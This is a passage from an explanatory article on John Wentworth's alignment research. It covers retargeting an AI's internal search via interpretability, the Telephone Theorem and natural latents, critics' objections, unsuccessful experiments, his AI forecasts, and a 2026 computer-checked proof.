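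Tyre wondered whether an AI would learn simpler rules first, such as not hurting people, while it was still too weak to model its raters. Some of these rules might survive. This seems to me the weakest point in Wentworth's case, because his low estimate depends on how much survives, which is an empirical question.

### Retargeting the search

*Retargeting the search* would avoid ratings by setting the AI's goal from the inside. Wentworth described it in 2022 in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. He assumed that the AI has a concept of some suitable target and contains a general-purpose search, a process that can look for ways to achieve any goal it is given. A satellite navigation system is a simple example, since the same program finds a route to any address.

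Researchers would first find the AI's concept of the target, such as what the user intends, or more likely express the target as a combination of the AI's concepts. They would then locate the AI's search process and replace its goal input with this target. They would probably have to repeat this throughout training so that the AI did not become dangerous before they retargeted it.

If it worked, this method would remove the inner alignment problem, in which training rewards one thing and the AI learns to pursue another. Somebody would still have to choose the right target. Wentworth did not think the method was robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal.

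Commenters under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* doubted that advanced AI would contain such a search. One pointed out that considering every plan takes far too much computation, so an AI must rely on heuristics, or rules of thumb, about which plans to consider. If those heuristics suit only its old goal, giving the AI a new one won't help much. Wentworth replied that a search can generate heuristics by ignoring some constraints. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance, which helps guide the search between any two points.

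A second commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program full of heuristics for winning. Those heuristics would be little help to a player who wanted as many pawns as possible, and the program's tables of solved endgames would be useless. Wentworth accepted that specialised systems work this way but didn't expect them to be AGIs, or to pose most of the risk. The first commenter also asked which search to change, since an AI would run many searches on subproblems. Wentworth would change only the outermost search and let it set the tasks for the others. The commenter found this design plausible but still expected real systems to depend more on specialised skills.

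The 2023 plan explains why retargeting needs a theory of abstraction. It starts from ROME, a technique that looks for simple components of a network's weights that seem to represent a particular concept and edits them. Wentworth expects this to be unreliable because such components are usually *polysemantic*, meaning they represent several unrelated things. He blames researchers for deciding in advance that neurons, or directions in the network's activity, are the natural units. His slogan is "We Don't Get To Choose The Ontology", where an ontology is a way of dividing something into parts. A biologist who insisted on describing a cell as a decision tree would need an enormous tree and might conclude that cells are hopelessly complicated.

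Someone who reads "the user's intention" off a network must know that the network's concept matches what people mean by those words, even in unfamiliar situations. Wentworth would like a theorem about which structures in brains and networks come to match the same natural abstractions in the world. Researchers would then know where to look and what each structure represents. The argument depends on natural units existing. In support, Wentworth points to biology, where he once expected evolved systems to be incomprehensible but later learned that they contain a lot of structure that people can understand.

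### Fuzzy edges and foreign minds

A commenter under the 2022 update worried that even if researchers find the right concept, safety could depend on borderline cases. An AI may understand trees well, but whether it does something terrible could depend on whether a palm counts as one. Wentworth answered that a natural abstraction is like a cluster of points, described by its average and spread, and needs no sharp boundary. The commenter replied that different training data would shift the cluster slightly and change how the AI classifies many borderline cases.

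Geometry gives this worry some support. The outermost 5% of a disc's radius contains about 10% of its area, but in a 100-dimensional ball the same 5% contains over 99% of the volume. Concepts are not uniform balls, so this is only suggestive. Still, a precise average doesn't settle borderline cases, and a powerful optimiser could create many of them. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* makes a similar objection to retargeting: an AI may have concepts for what people care about, but those concepts could be very fuzzy.

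A reader commenting on *The Plan − 2025 Update* argued that love and humour may be natural concepts only for minds built like human ones. Wentworth's 2020 post contains a partial answer. Trees are also a messy product of evolution, yet "tree" is a useful concept for anyone who has to predict trees. An AI that has to predict people has a similar reason to represent what they love. But the reader also pointed out that people's values change as they learn and reflect, in ways that depend on how their minds work. An AI would then need to aim at what people would want after that reflection, and it is much less clear that any AI would form this concept on its own.

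### Minutes and decades

Another objection, from a commenter on the 2025 update, is that minds don't store a goal in any single place. Human values are spread across habits, drives, principles and relationships. The commenter imagined editing a person so that they would prove a famous conjecture, print the proof on every planet in the galaxy and then destroy all intelligent life. This goal is simpler than human values, but no small edit seems likely to produce it. The commenter thought that after a century of neuroscience, someone might get a person to work on a maths problem for ten minutes before their ordinary values took over again.

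Another reader replied that people can easily plan for goals they don't hold, and that their plans for an arbitrary goal are not much worse than those for their own. Solving a hard problem also means switching between many subproblems, which requires a search ability that can quickly take on new goals. Wentworth had made a similar point in 2022, using the example of a colleague whose job had included designing an office, calming angry neighbours and shipping books abroad by Christmas. But that colleague presumably had his own reasons for doing the job, so the example is better evidence that people can plan flexibly than that their final goals can be replaced.

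Experiments on language models also support flexibility over short periods. In *activation steering*, researchers change the internal activity $h$ at some layer of a network while it runs:

$$h' = h+\alpha(\bar{h}_{+}-\bar{h}_{-})$$

Here $\bar{h}_{+}$ and $\bar{h}_{-}$ are averages over examples with and without the desired behaviour, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. According to *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026), Wu and colleagues used such a difference to change which software tool an AI agent chose from a menu. The agent then filled in the details the new tool required.

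However, an intervention can change what a model does without changing what it reasons from. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes a test that can tell these two kinds of change apart. The researchers trained seven-billion-parameter models to track a value through a series of operations, then altered the internal representation of that value without changing the visible working. For example, if the edit turned a 4 into a 7 and the next step was to add 2, a model that used the new value would continue with 9. The models did continue from the edited value. But according to the paper, an ordinary steering vector might just push a model towards a certain output, which isn't enough for retargeting.

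The tools are still crude. *Steer2Edit* (2026) criticises steering for treating every word and every component of a network alike, and *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) notes that steering can make a model's writing or reasoning worse. *VERS* (2026) is closer to Wentworth's idea of writing in the AI's own language. It translates a model's activity into an explanation in words, which researchers edit and convert back. This leaves open his question of whether the words mean the same thing in the model as they do to the people reading them.

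These edits change a choice, a style or an intermediate value, not a lasting goal. The commenter who raised the objection accepted that retargeting might work for minutes, but doubted that it would last for decades. If someone edited a clever person to work on a problem in number theory, and that person spent 50 years alone on an island with plenty of supplies, they would sooner or later ask why they were doing it. Removing the ability to ask would probably ruin their mathematics, because research depends on asking which questions are worthwhile. False memories of a promised reward might keep them going, but offering a real reward would be simpler.

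After thinking for a few hours, the commenter hadn't found an edit that would work but had become somewhat more hopeful about well-defined research problems. Giving an AI human values seemed harder, because the edit would have to survive everything the AI later learned and every change it made to itself.

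## The mathematics of abstraction and attempts to use it

Retargeting an AI's search only works if people can tell that a concept inside the AI matches one of their own. Wentworth developed his mathematics of abstraction partly to find out when people can tell this. One of its first results starts from a party game.

In Telephone, players whisper a message down a line and the errors pile up. Suppose the message is a yes or a no, and each player mishears it one time in ten. After 10 whispers the message is right about 55% of the time, and after 20 about 51%, barely better than guessing. *The Telephone Theorem*, Wentworth's 2021 post, treats the whole world as a game like this. Let $M_0\to M_1\to M_2\to\dots$ be a chain in which each stage depends only on the one before, such as the state of a gas at successive moments. The information that $M_n$ carries about $M_0$ can't rise from one stage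 to the next or fall below zero, so it has to level off, and far down the chain almost nothing more is lost. Information that travels far must therefore be approximately conserved, like the energy of the gas.

One reader thought the theorem was close to a tautology, since it amounts to saying that a chain can't keep losing information forever. The theorem also doesn't determine how much information survives. A chain could conserve all of it or none, but natural abstraction needs a small and useful remainder. Wentworth once called it "basically proven" that the world has such small summaries at large distances, but later agreed that this was too strong.

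### The criticisms of 2023

A later version of the theory replaced the chain with redundancy. Anyone can estimate how fast a gear is turning from a small patch of it, using the average velocity of the atoms there and their distance from the axle. If someone erases one patch and redraws it at random to fit the rest, then repeats this many times with other patches, the original jiggling of individual atoms is lost. The speed of rotation survives because the other patches still carry it. Wentworth sketched a proof that this surviving information accounts for all long-range connections in a system. Once someone knows it, any other fact about the system adds almost no information about variables far enough along an infinite list.

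Nate Soares tried to understand this theorem by working through small examples. He found an apparent counterexample, and learned from Wentworth that the theorem needed infinitely many variables. He then built an infinite example in which the finite versions did not approach the infinite one. He objected that there are only finitely many windows in the world, so the theorem did not apply to the concept of a window. Physicists often use equations that work in finite cases and ignore mathematicians' objections about infinity, but Wentworth's theorem worked only in the infinite case. Soares thought someone could probably repair it.

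Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner wrote a longer review the same year, with a full proof of the Telephone Theorem. They also worried about infinite limits. A gear's rotation matters to someone a few feet away, but noise wipes out information about it long before that information could reach another galaxy, so the interesting abstractions exist at middle distances.

They also pointed out that information theory doesn't account for how information is encoded. Some functions scramble a message so that it can be recovered in principle but not in practice. The scrambled text contains all the information in the original, so the two are mathematically equivalent. Two minds could share an abstraction in this sense and still be unable to understand each other.

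Their third objection was that the answer depends on how one divides the system into variables. Suppose a pair of particles has its centre at $+10$ or $-10$, and the first particle sits one unit to the right or left of the centre, with the second one unit to the other side. All four arrangements are equally likely. The first particle can be at 11, 9, −9 or −11, and its position determines the second's, so everything is redundant. But a physicist could equally well describe the pair by its centre and the first particle's offset from it. Those two numbers are independent, so nothing is redundant.

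Wentworth accepted most of the review. On the choice of variables, he answered that physics is local, which gives a strongly preferred way of dividing up the world. One reviewer replied that describing many particles by their centre of mass also seems perfectly reasonable. In his 2022 update, Wentworth had announced a proof that natural abstractions lead to a mathematically convenient family of probability distributions. The review reported that he had since told the reviewers the proof was wrong, and that he thought the statement itself was 80% likely to be false.

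### Natural latents

The repair came with *natural latents*, which Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, define by two conditions. Take two observed parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and a latent variable $\Lambda$. The first condition is *mediation*, which means that the parts are independent once $\Lambda$ is known:

$$P[X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda]=P[X_1\mid\Lambda]\,P[X_2\mid\Lambda].$$

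For example, the rolls of a loaded die are independent for anyone who knows how it is loaded. The second is *redundancy*, which means that either part alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$:

$$H(\Lambda\mid X_1)=0\quad\text{and}\quad H(\Lambda\mid X_2)=0.$$

Here $H(\Lambda\mid X_1)$ is the average uncertainty about $\Lambda$, in bits, that remains after seeing $X_1$. The colour of a bicycle in a photograph is roughly redundant, because any small patch of the frame shows it. A natural latent satisfies both conditions. In the approximate version, each condition may fail by a small number of bits.

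The central theorem is that any mediator determines anything redundant. The proof is short for two parts and no errors. Let $\Lambda$ be a mediator and let $R$ be redundant, so that $R=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. Fix a value of $\Lambda$, and let $q$ be the probability that $R=r$ given that value. The probability that $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ both equal $r$ is $q$, because they are always equal. It is also $q\times q$, because they are independent given $\Lambda$. So $q=q^2$, and $q$ must be 0 or 1. Each value of $R$ is therefore either certain or impossible given $\Lambda$, so $\Lambda$ determines $R$.

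If mediation fails by at most $\varepsilon_{\text{med}}$ bits and redundancy by at most $\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$, the theorem becomes

$$H(R\mid\Lambda)\le\varepsilon_{\text{med}}+2\varepsilon_{\text{red}}.$$

Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin of unknown bias, where every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias is an exact mediator, because the two batches are independent given the bias. The majority is nearly redundant, because it is usually the same in both batches. Someone who sees only the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty left about the majority in the first.

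A rough calculation supports that figure. The majority is in doubt only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. This has a probability of about 0.06 and leaves up to one bit of uncertainty. The theorem then guarantees that the bias determines the majority to within $0+2\times0.058\approx0.12$ bits. A normal approximation gives a true value of about 0.04, so the bound is about three times too large but still useful. The bound gets looser as the number of parts grows, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating 1,000 die rolls as two batches of 500 rather than as 1,000 separate parts.

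In the application to minds, Alice and Bob make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$ but may explain them with different latent variables, each of which must be a mediator. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses, so that someone could in principle translate his concept into hers. She has this guarantee if and only if her latent is natural.

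The "if" half follows from the central theorem, because Bob's latent is a mediator and Alice's is redundant. For the "only if" half, Bob could use $X_1$ itself as his latent, which is a mediator because nothing about $X_1$ remains uncertain once it is known. Alice's latent must then be a function of $X_1$ alone. Bob could instead use $X_2$, so Alice's latent must also be a function of $X_2$ alone, which makes it redundant.

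The theorem answers the objection about infinity, because two parts are enough and small errors in the conditions cause only small errors in the result. It answers the other objections less well. Alice and Bob must already agree on how to divide up what they observe. A function from Bob's concept to Alice's may exist but be impractical to compute. Alice and Bob must also make the same predictions, and an AI more capable than people will often predict better. The theorem allows Alice and Bob to disagree about other things, so it could still apply to the parts of the world that the AI and people predict equally well.

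A natural latent also has to exist, and often none does. An exact one exists only if some fact can be read from each part alone and explains everything the parts have in common. Suppose two weather stations each report rain on half of all days and agree on nine days out of ten. No nontrivial fact can be read with certainty from each report alone. Using the first station's report as the latent leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it given only the second, and using no latent leaves 0.53 bits of shared information unexplained. Nobody has shown that windows or trees have latents much closer to exact than these.

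### Trying it out

Wentworth first tried to apply the theory before he had natural latents. In 2022 he and Jeffery Andrade each tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on their neighbours. By his account this "basically did not work". He had more success with a small network that generates handwritten digits like those in MNIST, a standard image collection, though he was only asking whether he could move anything in the picture in any natural way.

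In late 2023 and early 2024, he and Lorell tried a more ambitious project, an image editor. They hoped to find natural latents inside a standard image-generating network and let users change them, so that someone could, for example, move one person's head. They tried the quickest and crudest method at every step, expecting to learn something even if it failed. After three to four months, the editor did not work well and they had learned little from it. Wentworth called the project "a pretty major mistake". He thought the results were about as good as those on the digits, but the editor needed much better ones. The two also spent several weeks on fluid mechanics, hoping for a simulator that would find its own large-scale summaries instead of relying on people to choose them, but got no notable results.

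These failures are weak evidence against the theory, because a rushed implementation can fail for many reasons. But the theory still has no practical success. Wentworth wrote in 2022 that fast theoretical progress with slow practical progress can be a sign that a theory is becoming disconnected from reality, though he wasn't yet worried. In 2023, Chan, Lang and Jenner complained that a hypothesis Wentworth regarded as empirical had gone years without a major test.

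He chose image networks because he considers the field's focus on language models a mistake. Text is already a high-level description written by people, so you can learn little from a statistical link between the words "human" and "dog" about where actual dogs stand in relation to actual humans. A network that draws them has to build both out of simpler patterns, and he wants to understand those patterns.

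Several interpretability researchers disagreed. One argued that the subject matter hardly affects the questions they can answer today, such as when networks become modular or how they correct internal errors. Another found images far messier than text, since an image is a grid of colour values seen from one camera angle, while words map fairly directly onto human concepts. Wentworth replied that how networks turn pixels into concepts is one of the main things researchers need to understand. Much of this dispute arises from different research goals. Either kind of model will probably do for studying general laws of how networks learn. Wentworth, however, wants to use networks to find out which abstractions the physical world contains, and images do seem the better choice for that.

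### The forecasts

At the end of 2022, Wentworth was slightly more optimistic than the year before. He gave a 40% chance that within one to two years alignment researchers would converge on decoding the internal language of neural networks. He privately estimated that the whole plan would take about eight years from 2021, with three for the core ideas and five for making them work in practice.

By the end of 2024 Wentworth had largely given up hope that the field would soon settle on a shared approach, and he put the chance of a good outcome "definitely below 50%". He and Lorell expected to do more of the work themselves, and estimated that they needed to become three to four times as productive to be on track. He thought this was possible because working with Lorell had already made him about three times as productive. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety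 research, estimates that between one and ten researchers work on the topic full-time.

His 2024 forecast for AI itself depended on whether the excitement about reasoning models was justified. These models, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, work through a problem at length before answering. His best guess, without much confidence, was that the excitement was very overblown. In that case, he thought AGI was still about ten years away and expected another AI winter, a slump in interest and funding, within the next year or so. If the excitement was justified, he thought AI that could improve itself without human help was perhaps two to three years away.

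The winter did not come. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) calculated that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. By then outside evaluators were also studying how fast AI research was accelerating, and one of them, METR, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

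Rising revenue fits Wentworth's short forecast better than his long one, which included an AI winter, though it doesn't show that AI can improve itself unaided. He had written that if time was short, any good outcome would probably require handing much of alignment research to AI. The main bottleneck would then be people's understanding of the problem.

### Physical systems, trained networks and a computer-checked proof

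The 2025 update to *The Plan* describes natural latents as a foothold rather than a finished theory. Wentworth and Lorell are looking for the next foothold in physical systems and in technical diagrams. In physical systems, natural latents may identify which variables belong in a high-level law, such as pressure and temperature for a gas, but they don't supply the law. Nor do they settle how to represent the variables or how to fill in realistic small-scale detail given the large-scale summary. With diagrams, Wentworth and Lorell wonder why so many consist of boxes joined by lines. One commenter suggested that people only draw diagrams of things simple enough to follow. For example, nobody draws one to explain why methanol freezes at −98°C rather than −96°C, because it would need a vast number of arrows.

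The second place is trained networks, where Wentworth and Lorell would like to learn how networks store patterns from their surroundings without knowing the patterns in advance. They could then look inside networks trained on images or video to discover which abstractions the world contains. This depends on different networks converging on similar representations, and the evidence for that is mixed. Researchers can often align or merge the insides of separately trained networks. But Chan, Lang and Jenner cite an experiment in which networks with the same architecture, given the same data in the same order, learned different representations for the same algebra task. The objection that what a network learns depends on the path training takes also applies here.

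A commenter on the 2025 update thought that the approach generalises too quickly from a few examples, a fault for which Francis Bacon criticised the followers of Aristotle. The commenter also thought that natural latents lump together particular objects, such as one rigid body, and categories, such as "tree". Another commenter compared the search for a formula for good concepts to a search for the formula for a strong economy, which depends on many separate ideas. A reader of the 2023 review had pointed out that a rug, a jumper and a bottle on the floor make three objects, but nobody can read "three" off any one of them. Someone could perhaps recover the number by comparing many sets of three, though this seems a strained account of such a basic concept. The theorems hold wherever their conditions are met, but the theory lacks a broad survey of how often ordinary concepts meet them.

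The main new result of 2026 is that Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found an invalid step in a proof Wentworth and Lorell had announced in 2025. The proof concerned Wentworth and Lorell's earlier, looser definition of redundancy, under which someone who has seen one part learns nothing more about the latent from the other. Latents of this kind, which they call *stochastic*, can include irrelevant noise, such as an extra coin toss, and are easier to look for in data but give weaker guarantees. The proof was meant to show that whenever an approximate stochastic latent exists, so does an approximate natural latent in the strict sense, with errors at most about nine times as large. In *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, the post with the proof, they predicted that nearly all their later work would build on it. The forum version of *Natural Latents* now carries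 a note about the flaw, which does not affect the translation theorem but removes the assurance that the strict definition covers the looser cases.

On 11 August 2026, Lorell posted a new proof that the total error of the best strict latent is at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic one. He worked on it for about a month with language models, which wrote it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. With this factor, a stochastic latent with an error of 0.001 bits guarantees a strict one with an error below 1.8 bits, which is useless for a yes-or-no quantity that contains just one bit. Contributors using AI models have since reduced the factor to 96, which lowers the bound in this example to about 0.1 bits. Lorell's numerical tests suggest that the true factor is near 2. Another contributor, working mainly with GPT-5.6, extended the result to any number of parts,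 but doubted that the problem mattered much for the wider research programme.

Lorell did not write the proof out in prose because he considered it too ugly to present. He is looking for a shorter one that people can follow, preferably one that also shows how to construct the strict latent.
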